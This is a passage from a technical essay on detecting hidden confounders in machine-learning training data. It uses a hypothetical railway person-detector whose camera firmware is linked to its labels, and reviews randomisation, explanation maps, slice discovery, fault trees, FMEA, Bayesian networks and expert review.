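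The original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), where they defended the use of blocks and blamed the length of the new sessions, which ran for 20 minutes compared with about four in their own. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) reports that six attempts with nine classifiers and random order all gave chance results, and that accuracy also drops to chance when the training and test sessions show the images in different orders. Shorter sessions may well reduce the drift, but each class still has its own block, so we can't tell from the original data how much of the accuracy came from the pictures.

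The ovarian cancer research had a similar fault. For one of its datasets, the laboratory ran all the healthy samples before all the cancer samples, and a machine breakdown mainly affected the later ones. The researchers answered that they had planned this order. Baggerly and colleagues replied that a claim of 100% accuracy means little unless the order is balanced or random. Randomising is now ordinary in such work, and *A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers* describes assigning each sample's batch and position before processing.

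Random assignment balances factors only on average, and the number of draws matters more than the number of images. Suppose the railway has 20 cameras, ten on each firmware version, and draws lots for which ten will film people and which ten will film empty track. There is an 18% chance that at least seven of the ten cameras filming people will have the same firmware version. Taking thousands of images with each camera would not correct that imbalance, so it is better for every camera to film both kinds of scene.

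Paired data allow a stronger test. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes twice under the same conditions, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave 47 image networks one photograph from a pair and had each network find the other among many distractors. One network was right almost always when the distractors came from a different type of camera than the first photograph, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Because the scenes were the same, only the camera could explain the difference.

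Random assignment can't break a link between the label and something that comes with the object being recorded. If everyone who walks on the track for the filming wears the same orange jacket, the jacket is linked to the label whichever camera is used. Random assignment is also often impossible. A hospital cannot assign diseases to patients, a railway cannot put children or real trespassers in front of moving trains, and nobody can randomise how an archive was collected after the event. In these cases the team can still randomise part of the process, such as which scanner each patient goes to or the order in which a laboratory runs its samples.

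### Which of these tests would expose the firmware

A background-only test would probably reveal the confounder if its trace covers the whole frame. The developers would put a rectangle over every person and a similar one over part of each empty scene, so that the rectangle itself doesn't reveal the label. A classifier that could detect the trace would then score about 90%. Such traces are often detectable. When Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95% of each photograph, the best networks could still identify which of nine makes of camera had taken it more than 30% of the time.

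The 90% score would not show that the firmware was the cause, because a platform edge or a person's shadow might also predict the label. The developers could instead uncover only a strip of sky. If the score stayed high, the likely causes would be the light, the weather or the camera. They have records of time and weather, so they could balance the images on both and run the test again. A score that was still high would point to the camera.

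Test results on new data depend on which firmware the new cameras run. The table gives the share of people that each of two hypothetical models detects. One uses only the firmware trace. The other recognises 90% of people without the trace and relies on it for the rest, who are small or dim.

| Test data | Model that uses only the trace | Model that uses it for small or dim figures |
|---|---|---|
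| Held-out set from the first collection | 90% | 99% |
| Independent set, all version 1 | 0% | 90% |
| Independent set, all version 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Versions assigned at random | 50% | 95% |

An independent set filmed entirely on version 2 would make both models look better at detecting people, and only false alarms would reveal the problem. The first model would raise a false alarm at every empty scene, but the second might raise one only where a distant signpost looked a little like a person. If the second team repeated the original filming plan, the scores would stay at 90% and 99%.

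With random assignment, the team would have a record of which camera filmed each scene. The second model's fall from 99% to 95% might still look like the effect of worse weather, but the people it missed, about 20 out of 400, would all have been filmed by version 1 cameras. Because the cameras were assigned at random, differences between the scenes would be an unlikely explanation, and the team would ask what those cameras had in common. This works only if both versions are in use during filming. If the railway has already moved every camera to one version, the result is the same as for an independent set filmed on that version.

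Random assignment is the most reliable of the three tests for this fault, and the background-only test takes the least work because it needs no new images.

### Explanation maps

Developers can also examine the model itself with an explanation map, which colours each pixel of an image by how much it seems to have contributed to the model's output. Such maps became popular partly through a 2019 study in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was linked to the class, and many people concluded that the map had revealed a shortcut.

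Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether explanations help people who do not already suspect a particular signal. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to that class once the signal was added. The explanations they tested were saliency maps, scores for concepts that the user names, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an output.

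A user who knew about a visible signal could confirm it with the maps and concept scores. Neither worked reliably for the blur, even when the user knew about it. The maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the classifiers that relied on a planted signal:

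| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had concept scores and knew about the possible signals rejected the faulty model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanations may detect unknown signals. Its measure compares explanations from networks that rely on a signal with explanations from networks that do not. Adebayo and colleagues had made a similar comparison on images without the tag, and three of the four types of map differed noticeably between the two kinds of network. But a developer with an unknown confounder can't make this comparison, because they have no confounder-free network.

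Later evidence weakens the case for these maps further. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures and trained networks on them. The networks clearly used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer linked to the animal. Other networks were trained on data where the watermark was equally common in both classes. All five types of map highlighted the watermark in both sets of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 61% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the network had trained on a linked watermark explained at most 3%. The maps mostly highlighted bright or sharp-edged features, as did a simple edge filter that used no network.

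A firmware trace is harder to see on a map than a watermark, because it may be spread over the whole frame. When Clark and colleagues also linked the overall lightness of images to their class, four of the five types of map gave much the same results whether or not the network had learned that link. Sourget and colleagues warn of the same problem with scanner noise.

### Clustering explanations and searching for concepts

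Looking at maps one at a time is slow, and some images may not contain the confounder. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a map for every image and groups similar maps together. A person then examines each group and decides whether it reflects a sensible way of recognising the object. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, could not get usable groups for four of their nine dataset versions. They needed extensive tuning for some of the successes, and doubt that someone who did not already know the confounder could have repeated them.

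Other recent methods search inside the network for concepts nobody has named. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. It argues that they are much better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on ones the user already knows, where they have done poorly. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates part of the search. Its method maps how concepts inside an image network feed into one another, then flags any concept that the network uses for a class but that rarely appears with that class in a mixture of three public image collections. This comparison would be of little use in the train example, because those collections would not contain the railway's firmware.

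*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to sound. Any developer could copy one of its checks, which is to run the same network with and without a suspected background sound and measure the difference. Removing the background significantly reduced performance for four pairs of sounds, including birds with wind and cars with male speech, but not for every pair, so not every link in the data had become a shortcut in the model.

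These methods can suggest where to look, and they may improve quickly. But a person still has to recognise what a feature means, and may not notice a slight smear that the images share. An assurance case should therefore not treat sensible-looking explanations as evidence that the model has no shortcut.

### Searching for groups of errors

Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes. It takes a labelled test or validation set and the model's outputs, and searches for a slice, which is a group of similar inputs with an unusually high error rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the condition as:

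average error in the slice > average error over all the data + a chosen margin

The inputs should also be similar enough for a person to see what they have in common. *HiBug2* (2025) describes how early methods did this by representing each image as a list of numbers, clustering the failures and asking experts or captioning software to describe each cluster.

This works well when the test set contains enough exceptions to the link. In a well-known example, many patients with collapsed lungs in the training images already had a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that an earlier network scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Newer methods find such groups well on standard benchmarks. *CB-SLICE* (2026) beat an older method by up to about 65 percentage points on Waterbirds, where a bird's species is linked to its background. *GH-ESD*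 (2025) extends the search to object detection, which is closer to the train camera's task, and notes that most existing benchmarks use whole-image classification and simplified confounders.

If the test set shares the confounder completely, the shortcut causes no errors there, so slice discovery has nothing to find. If the link is very strong but incomplete, there are few errors to examine. Delzer and Bender trained a network to find cancer in tissue images where the hospital's colour cast matched the label 98% of the time. It scored 99.0% on 200 validation images, making only two mistakes, too few for any clustering method to reveal much. On test data where every combination of colour and label was equally common, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst combination.

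On the train data, the model that uses the trace only for small or dim figures would miss about ten of the 1,000 people in the held-out set. Slice discovery might well group those ten as "small, dim figures". That description is accurate, but it could lead the team to add more pictures of small, dim people from the same filming campaign, most of them again on version 2. The score on the held-out set might then improve while the model relied on the firmware as much as before. If the team ran slice discovery on the randomly assigned images instead, it would have twice as many misses from fewer than half as many people, and a record of which camera took each image.

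## Listing possible confounders with a fault tree

A test can reveal that a detector misses people filmed by certain cameras, but somebody still has to think of the cause, and the dataset has a column for camera firmware only if somebody asked for one. Developers can look for missing columns more methodically by starting from the accident and working backwards through its possible causes. Safety engineers commonly do this with fault tree analysis. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends the method to project managers for tracing the risks of AI systems in general.

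### Gates, basic events and minimal cut sets

The analyst writes an unwanted outcome, called the top event, at the top of the page and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst joins the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, or with an AND gate if all of them must be present. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause until reaching basic events, which the tree does not break down further.

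For example, a warning lamp at a level crossing goes dark if the bulb fails, or if the mains supply and the backup battery both fail. The top event, the lamp going dark, therefore sits above an OR gate whose inputs are the bulb failure and an AND gate that joins the mains and battery failures.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The lamp has two: a failed bulb alone, and a loss of mains power together with a flat battery. Engineers usually look first at cut sets with a single member, because that one event is enough to cause the top event. If the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. With a 2% chance of losing the mains and a 5% chance of a flat battery, the probability of both is 0.1%.

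*Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2022) sets out two assumptions of ordinary fault trees. Every event either occurs or does not, and the tree is monotonic, meaning that an additional fault can cause the top event but never prevent it. Both assumptions are reasonable for lamps and batteries, but less so for confounders.

### Safety analysis for datasets

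ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production road vehicles and has a clause on dataset safety analysis. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers should analyse a dataset when they write its requirements, when they design it, and when they collect and label it. Each gap they find should lead to a further requirement. The specification does not cover trains, but a railway could follow the same procedure.

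ISO/PAS 8800 lists independence as a dataset property, meaning that information should not leak between the training and test sets through shared sources or collection methods. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of collecting all the data on the same streets, in the same weather and traffic. They also describe a study of two road-mapping datasets whose training and test sets contained data from the same places. When the researchers split the data so that the two sets covered different places, performance dropped significantly.

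They compare four methods of analysis:

| Method | What the analyst does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data | Searches broadly for gaps | Takes a lot of labour and relies on expert judgement |
| Fault tree | Works back from a hazard to its causes | Shows how causes combine, and can support probabilities | Needs the hazard in advance, and becomes complex with many scenarios |
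| FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) | Lists how each item or step could fail and works forward to the effects | Gives detailed results that a team can act on | Takes a lot of labour and may miss interactions |
| STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) | Looks for unsafe control actions in the way parts of the system interact | Finds hazards that arise from interactions | Needs expertise and produces many scenarios to rank |

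Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods, with HAZOP and STPA early on to find hazards, and fault trees and FMEA for detailed checks. Their comparison is a judgement, because they did not apply the four methods to one dataset and count what each one found. One requirement in their worked example is at least 10,000 images, all annotated. The train data has exactly 10,000 labelled images, so it would meet this requirement even though it still contains the firmware confounder.

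HAZOP guidewords can lead an analyst to a confounder if they are applied to the right factor. An analyst who applies "less" to the cameras might ask whether some supplied fewer images of people, but one who applies it only to weather, time and site would not. Researchers are also adapting HAZOP to systems with learned components, as Qi, Conmy and colleagues do in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. However, according to Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, practitioners seldom try to anticipate the hazards of machine-learning products, so few developers get as far as choosing between methods.

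### Failure modes in the data pipeline

FMEA has the most detailed version for machine learning. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from service, and provides a template prefilled with possible failures, causes and remedies for each. The team using it rates every failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

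Failures that are hard to detect can rank first. In an example from *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a model that is not robust scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. The product of these scores, 240, is the highest in the analysis, although several other failures are rated more severe.

Several rows of the template come close to the train's problem. Schmitt and colleagues note that sensor firmware changes during development and can make data inconsistent, and they recommend standard formats, consistency checks and version control. They also warn that slow collection can leave a team with data from the wrong season, and that a test set derived from the training data gives a false sense of reliability. A team that worked through these rows would probably start recording firmware versions. But the firmware row is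 about inconsistent data, and the train images are consistent with each other, so the team could mark the row as done without comparing firmware versions with labels. Schmitt and colleagues say the method still needs a proof of concept.

Carter, Chan and colleagues made an earlier proposal for aviation in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023). They object that most dataset checks count how many items have each attribute without considering how dangerous it would be if the data lacked one. In their data hazard analysis, the team starts from the hazards of the whole system and works out how missing or faulty data could contribute to them. If a gap remains, the team can generate synthetic data or add a safety requirement elsewhere in the system, and it must tell the certification authority about any gap it leaves open.

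Carter and colleagues give CV-HAZOP as an example of the kind of list they want. It is a catalogue in which computer-vision experts recorded 1,469 ways that a scene or a camera can cause problems. Carter and colleagues offer their whole approach as a starting point for discussion and do not report a trial of it.

The paper's most useful point about unrecorded confounders is that the analysis should come before anyone selects or collects data. At that stage, the railway can record firmware by adding one line to a form. After filming, the team has to rely on maintenance logs that may not exist.

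### A tree for the train camera

The four decisions behind the firmware confounder were all ordinary practice. The railway upgraded some cameras, the team filmed its volunteers in one campaign, a developer split the images at random, and the operator later put every camera on the same firmware version. Carter and colleagues note that FMEA typically follows single failures, so an analyst using it could examine each decision and find nothing wrong. A fault tree can show why the decisions are dangerous in combination.

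The following tree is constructed, like the rest of the train example.

- Top event: the detector misses a person in service because it relies on a confounder. This requires all of the following (AND):
  - A variable is linked to the label in the training data. Any of these sources is enough (OR):
    - scene choice
    - site
    - sensor and firmware
    - crew
    - time
    - labelling
    - preprocessing
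    - synthetic data
  - The variable leaves a trace in the image.
  - The link changes in service.
  - The test set shares the link.

The test set belongs in the tree because if it lacked the link, the team would probably notice and correct the problem before the detector entered service.

The tree has eight minimal cut sets, each containing one source and the three other conditions, and all four must concern the same variable. If the volunteers' jackets are linked to the label, it does not matter that firmware leaves a trace or that the site will change. The analyst therefore has to go through the tree once for each source, or redraw it with a separate AND gate for each.

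The third condition also needs careful wording, because the direction of the firmware change matters. Moving every camera to version 2 would cause false alarms instead of missed people, and false alarms belong in a different tree with a different top event. "Cameras in service run version 1" is therefore a better basic event here than "firmware changes in service", which is too vague.

The detector may find the person even when all four conditions hold. Training may have produced a model that ignores the trace, or the person may be close and well lit. The gate treats the four conditions as sufficient for a missed detection, which is a cautious simplification.

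Because the gate is an AND gate, the team can block a cut set by preventing any one of its four inputs. For firmware, the team could film both kinds of scene with both versions, which breaks the link between version and scene. It could try to remove the firmware's trace by reprocessing all the images, although in the skin-lesion audit some trace of the original format or equipment survived resizing and cropping. It could forbid changes to the camera software until the detector has passed a new test. Or it could collect an independent test set, which would not stop the model from relying on the firmware but would give the team a chance to discover it in time.

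### What to do with each leaf

Listing the sources under the OR gate is useful only if each one leads to an action, such as adding a metadata field, running a test, changing how the team collects data, or recording an assumption in the assurance case.

| Source | Possible link in the train data | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Scene choice | Every volunteer wore an orange jacket | Change in collection: vary the clothing, and put orange objects in some empty scenes |
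| Site | Most people were at the southern site | Test: count the labels at each site, then test on a site that supplied no training images |
| Sensor and firmware | Version 2 took most of the images with people | New field: find past versions in the maintenance logs, and record the version from now on |
| Crew | The crew that filmed people mounted its cameras lower | New fields for crew and camera height; have every crew film both kinds of scene |
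| Time | People come from a summer campaign, and empty track from an all-year archive | Change in collection: film people in the other seasons too |
| Labelling | The labelling tool saves a new copy of an image whenever someone draws a box around a person | Test: compare the file encoding of images with and without people |
| Preprocessing | An old script compressed the archive, which is nearly all empty track | Assumption, if the original files are gone: the compression does not affect the detector's output |
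| Synthetic data | The team generated pictures of children on the track, but no empty scenes | Change in collection: generate the same scenes without the children |

The choice of scenes in a dataset can create links that look absurd once someone points them out. ImageNet took its pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that crabs in them often appear on dinner plates.

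A team might never come up with the labelling row by thinking about railways. Suppose the tool compresses each image again when it saves the new copy. Every picture with a person then has one compression history and every picture of empty track has another, so compression history predicts the label perfectly. Checking weather, time, site and firmware would not reveal this. The experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, in which networks learned to use compression settings, suggests that a detector could learn this difference too. In service, no image passes through the labelling tool, so the link disappears as soon as the detector is deployed. Once somebody suspects the tool, the team can easily fix the problem by saving every image again with the same settings.

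The team has to make an assumption for the preprocessing row because it cannot recover the original files. It could still look for evidence by compressing new images at several plausible settings and checking how much the detector's output changes. The assurance case would then contain the assumption, the settings the team tried and the results. A reviewer who knows that the old script also sharpened the images could then object.

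The other inputs to the AND gate help the team decide which rows to deal with first. Orange jackets are plainly visible, most people who stray onto a railway do not wear them, and a random split puts the same volunteers in both the training and test sets. All four conditions hold for the jackets, so that row is urgent. Site is less urgent if the team has already tested the detector at a site that was not in the training data. The team should mark a condition as absent only if it has evidence, or it will be tempted to write "probably leaves no trace" beside every source that would take a lot of work to investigate.

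Language models can now help draft fault trees. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) contains 126 fault trees for complex equipment in 24 fields. Experts wrote three of them, and two language models drafted the rest from those examples. Experts then reviewed the drafts for logical correctness and compliance with the format's rules. A railway could ask a model for further sources in the same way, with little effort. But a logically correct tree can still lack a cause, and a review for correctness might not find the omission.

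### Completeness

The constructed tree includes a firmware leaf because firmware is the fault in the example. A team without that hindsight might have listed only "lens, resolution and frame rate" under "sensor", and the finished tree would have looked just as thorough. Nobody can tell from an OR gate with eight inputs whether there should be a ninth, so the claim that the list is complete rests on the same kind of assumption as the list of credible hazards in the GSN example. Estimating how many items experts miss requires separate evidence about experts.

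Practical limits can shorten the list further. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) asked two experienced specialists what degrades the performance of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Such factors are triggering conditions, circumstances in service that turn a latent weakness into a hazardous output. The final model contained truncation, occlusion, weather, road condition, illumination and reflection. Adee and colleagues call such lists non-exhaustive, and they chose the factors partly by what their equipment could collect. That makes sense for their purpose, which was to estimate the strength of each factor from about 20,000 recorded instances. Choosing factors this way would be a mistake in a search for unrecorded confounders, because it would remove the variables being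 sought. If the railway cannot recover the firmware versions, the firmware leaf should stay in the tree with an assumption attached.

Software that builds fault trees from data can also miss unrecorded confounders. The method in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* takes a table with one column for each basic event and one for the top event, and searches for gates that fit the data. It can discover how recorded causes combine, but it cannot add causes that are missing from the table.

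*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr et al., 2022) proposes a check that fault trees lack. After drawing a diagram of causes, the analyst measures how well those causes explain when the effect occurs. In the paper's main example, a slippery road, something is probably missing from the diagram if weather, temperature, tyres and vehicle dynamics leave much of the variation in grip unexplained. A similar check could help the railway, but only after the detector has made enough mistakes to explain, and it will make few such mistakes on a test set that shares the confounder.

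The railway team can at least show in the fault tree that its list of sources may be incomplete. Fault trees use a diamond for an event that the analyst has chosen not to develop, so the team can add a diamond labelled "any other source" under the OR gate. The team cannot investigate that leaf directly. But the AND gate still applies, so an independent test set or random assignment of cameras and crews can block sources that nobody listed. A missing leaf therefore does the most damage when the team has relied entirely on separate actions for each leaf.

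A team also has to choose a fault tree's top event before building the tree. The railway knows that missing a person is a hazard, but it may not have considered, for example, that frequent false alarms could stop a train in a tunnel and lead passengers to climb out. A fault tree for the first hazard would not uncover the second. This is one reason to carry out a HAZOP or STPA first, as Abbaspour and colleagues recommend. The top event of the constructed tree also includes confounding as the cause. A team would normally start with "the detector misses a person" and reach confounders as one branch among several, beside dirty lenses and computer faults.

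No one appears to have published a trial of fault trees built specifically to find confounders in a dataset. The closest work, *Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems by Fault Tree and Testing* (Aoki, Kawakami and colleagues, 2018), extends fault trees to handle datasets, uses them to derive the recognition rate that a system needs, and tests statistically whether a classifier of handwritten characters achieves it. This shows that a tree can help to set a target for testing, but not that people who draw trees think of more confounders than people who make a list. Researchers could test that by planting several confounders in a dataset, giving half the teams a tree to fill in and the other half a blank page, and counting how many confounders each group names. Until someone does, the case for the method is that it has long been used elsewhere and that it makes people consider labelling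 tools as well as weather.

### Causes that depend on each other

A team might also want to calculate a probability from the tree. Standard calculations assume that basic events are independent, but in a dataset they often are not.

Suppose an expert estimates a 10% chance that firmware is linked to the label in the training data, a 50% chance that it leaves a usable trace, and a 20% chance that the operator moves every camera to version 1. The test set is a random part of the same collection, so it also has a 10% chance of containing the link. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.1%. But the test set contains the link whenever the training set does, so this last condition doesn't lower the probability any further. If the other three events are independent, the correct figure is 1%, ten times higher.

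Assuming independence can also overstate the chance that at least one source is linked to the label. If each of the eight sources had a 10% chance of a link, that chance would be 57% if the links were independent, but 10% if a single filming campaign would create all eight links or none. An analyst who notices that two basic events are the same can draw one event in both places and correct the calculation, but partial dependence is harder to handle.

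*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram that allows for dependence between events. Arrows in the network run from causes to effects, and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. One cause can have arrows to several effects, and events can have more than two values.

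Gansch and colleagues give the example of a car with two sensors that both detect objects. Small or hidden objects impair the first sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the second. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, but in the network, dense traffic and small size both make an object more likely to be hidden. They calculate two standard measures of importance for each condition. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of a miss rises with the probability of the condition. Risk reduction worth is the overall probability of a miss divided by the probability of a miss when the condition is absent.

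| Condition | Birnbaum importance (× 10⁻⁴), fault tree | Birnbaum importance (× 10⁻⁴), network | Risk reduction worth, fault tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |

Hidden objects rank third by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree but first in the network, and small objects fall from second to last. A team that used the tree to set priorities would have started with a problem other than hidden objects. Gansch and colleagues attribute the change in rank for hidden objects to the influence of traffic.

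The infinite values have another cause. In the fault tree, the second sensor fails only when traffic is dense and the object is distant, so removing either condition makes a miss impossible. In the network, the gates are imperfect, so the sensor sometimes fails without both conditions. Because the comparison changes the gates as well as the dependence, the table does not isolate the effect of assuming independence. Dense traffic can also hide objects from the first sensor, a link that the tree leaves out, but this raises the probability of a miss by only 0.08 in 10,000, compared with 2.86 in 10,000 through the second sensor.

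Dependence also affects how a team should interpret its data. In the network, a miss is 2.49 times as likely overall as it is for objects in full view. But removing whatever hides the objects would reduce misses by a factor of only 1.97, because objects in full view also tend to be large and in light traffic.

In a smaller example, Gansch and colleagues show that mistaking a correlation for a cause can make a system worse. A camera misses 5.5% of objects overall, but their probability tables imply that it misses only 4.8% in bright scenes. Bright scenes are mostly sunny, and the camera does better in them because of the good weather. An engineer who attributed the improvement to brightness might decide to brighten every image. When they modelled that step, the overall miss rate rose to 5.66%. A step based on the causal analysis, which moved images towards medium brightness, reduced the overall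 rate to 5.39%.

Gansch and colleagues chose the probabilities behind these figures to resemble a realistic perception system, rather than measuring them on a working one. They leave validation on real data to future work. The differences show what can happen when causes depend on each other, but they might be larger or smaller in real systems.

For the train, a network would handle the shared test set and the single filming campaign better than a tree. Someone would still have to think of firmware, because Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the structure and to learn only the probabilities from data. If the railway has no record of which firmware version each image was taken with, it can't learn the probabilities for that part of the network from data.

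## Expert review and how many confounders it misses

The railway is more likely to think of firmware if it asks people who know different parts of how the data was produced and how the trains will run.

### Who should review, and what they need to see

| Reviewer | What they might know about the train data |
|---|---|
| Film crew | They filmed the volunteers just after an upgrade, all in the same orange jackets |
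| Camera engineer | The two firmware versions sharpen edges differently |
| Railway operator | Every camera will soon run version 1 |
| Labeller | The labelling tool saves a new copy of any image with a box in it |
| Independent assessor | Similar datasets have failed for reasons the team has not considered |

Nobody listed in the table could identify the firmware confounder alone, because doing so takes one fact each from the crew, the engineer and the operator. The assessor may know least about the railway, but has no stake in the launch date. But expertise does matter. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites research on software inspection in which the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

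Reviewers also need more than the finished dataset and its specification. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) used language models to plant nine defects in each of 47 software design documents, to write a conversation in which the developer had settled each design, and to review the result. Reviewers with the conversation found 94.8% of the agreed decisions that the document left out, while reviewers with only the document found 62.4%. Where the document contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation, the first group found 98.3% of the contradictions and the second found 0.2%. The 0.2% is by design, because Farrag discarded contradictions that a reader could detect from the document alone. The two groups did about equally well on errors visible in the document itself.

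These reviewers were models, but people also can't notice a departure from an agreement they have never seen. The railway should therefore give its reviewers the filming plan, the crew's messages, the maintenance logs and the labelling tool's settings, as well as the images.

Some relevant facts aren't written down in any document. *Robust Machine Learning in Critical Care* (Staron, Odenstedt Hergès and colleagues, 2021) describes how software engineers and physicians at a hospital worked together on monitoring patients during surgery on a neck artery. The whole team went through the procedure minute by minute alongside the recorded data. The engineers learned, for instance, that moving a cloth on the patient's head can disturb the brain signal. The paper covers only one project and has no comparison, but the method is easy to copy. For example, the reviewers could spend a day watching a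 crew as it films.

### Separate lists before a meeting

Each reviewer should list possible confounders alone before the group meets. Otherwise the first suggestion, or the most senior person's, tends to set the topic. In the inspection studies that Farrag summarises, reviewers sometimes discarded findings at the meetings held to collect them, though pooling the separate lists could raise more false alarms. A false alarm about a confounder takes an afternoon to check, so it is usually worth accepting more of them to avoid losing findings.

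The same summary describes an experiment in which inspectors who read with a particular scenario in mind found more faults than those who used a checklist or no method. To look for confounders this way, a labeller could follow one image through the labelling tool while the camera engineer follows it from the sensor to the disk.

The meeting is still needed to combine the crew's filming dates with the engineer's upgrade dates. A sensible rule lets the group add items freely but requires a written reason for removing one.

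### Two cases in which people found a confounder

Reviewers can also predict what the data should look like before they see it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, did this with 24,508 intensive-care cases. An algorithm produced 126 rules for predicting death in hospital, each defining a group of patients by a few measurements such as age and heart rate. Fifteen clinicians, who weren't shown the death rates, judged how much belonging to each group would raise or lower the risk of death. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules once by the clinicians' judgement and once by the actual death rate, and examined the rules whose two ranks differed most.

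In one such group, patients with very low scores on a coma scale died less often than the clinicians expected. The database listed patients on a breathing tube with the lowest score because nobody could assess how responsive they were. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one.

The other discrepancy concerned a ratio that measures how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Clinicians considered a high ratio a good sign, but patients with one were at higher risk than the clinicians expected. The algorithm had learned to use the ratio as a sign that a patient had a breathing tube. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and hardly any of them had a tube, while 60% of patients with a measured ratio had one. Among patients above the cut-off in one rule, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

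The original dataset did not record whether patients had breathing tubes, so the researchers had to reconstruct this confounder from a later version of the database. They could then predict it from the other variables with 97% accuracy. A check on whether the model used sensible variables would have found nothing wrong, because the oxygen ratio was the most important variable both for predicting death and for explaining the clinicians' answers, though for different reasons.

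Gennatas and colleagues attributed the disagreement on six of the twelve rules with the largest differences to the clinicians' errors rather than to the data. The clinicians had overrated the danger of being over 80 and underrated that of some abnormal blood test results. Dropping the rules with the most disagreement improved predictions for later patients, but keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made those predictions worse.

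The railway could use the same method by asking its staff what share of each site's images should show a person, then investigating any site where the actual share differs widely from their answers.

In the other case, Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, trained networks to recognise spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, in images of cells from 12 patients and 15 healthy people of similar age, race and sex. In each of 12 tests they held out one patient and one healthy person. The networks did better than chance in the 11 tests where the two people's cells came from different laboratories, but not in the one where they came from the same laboratory. The networks may therefore have learned to recognise the laboratory. A single exception is weak evidence, and the researchers accept that those two people's cells may have been unusual.

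Their second dataset contained nerve cells with and without a mutation linked to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The number of cells in an image alone predicted the mutation about as well as a network that used the whole image. The researchers could compute cell density from the images, so it needed no metadata field. A camera engineer could similarly suggest measuring edge sharpness, and the railway could calculate it for all 10,000 images. If sharpness were linked to the label, the team would have something specific to explain.

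Both papers report cases where people found hidden confounders. They don't show how often people find them, because a review that misses a confounder rarely leads to a publication.

### A trace that experts could not see

The clinicians noticed death rates that made no medical sense to them, but people cannot see some traces in images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the networks scored an AUC of at least 0.91.

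The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. No part of the image was essential for predicting race, and one ninth of it was usually almost enough. The networks still did well after a filter had removed everything but fine detail from the images, although the radiologists on the team could not tell that these were X-rays.

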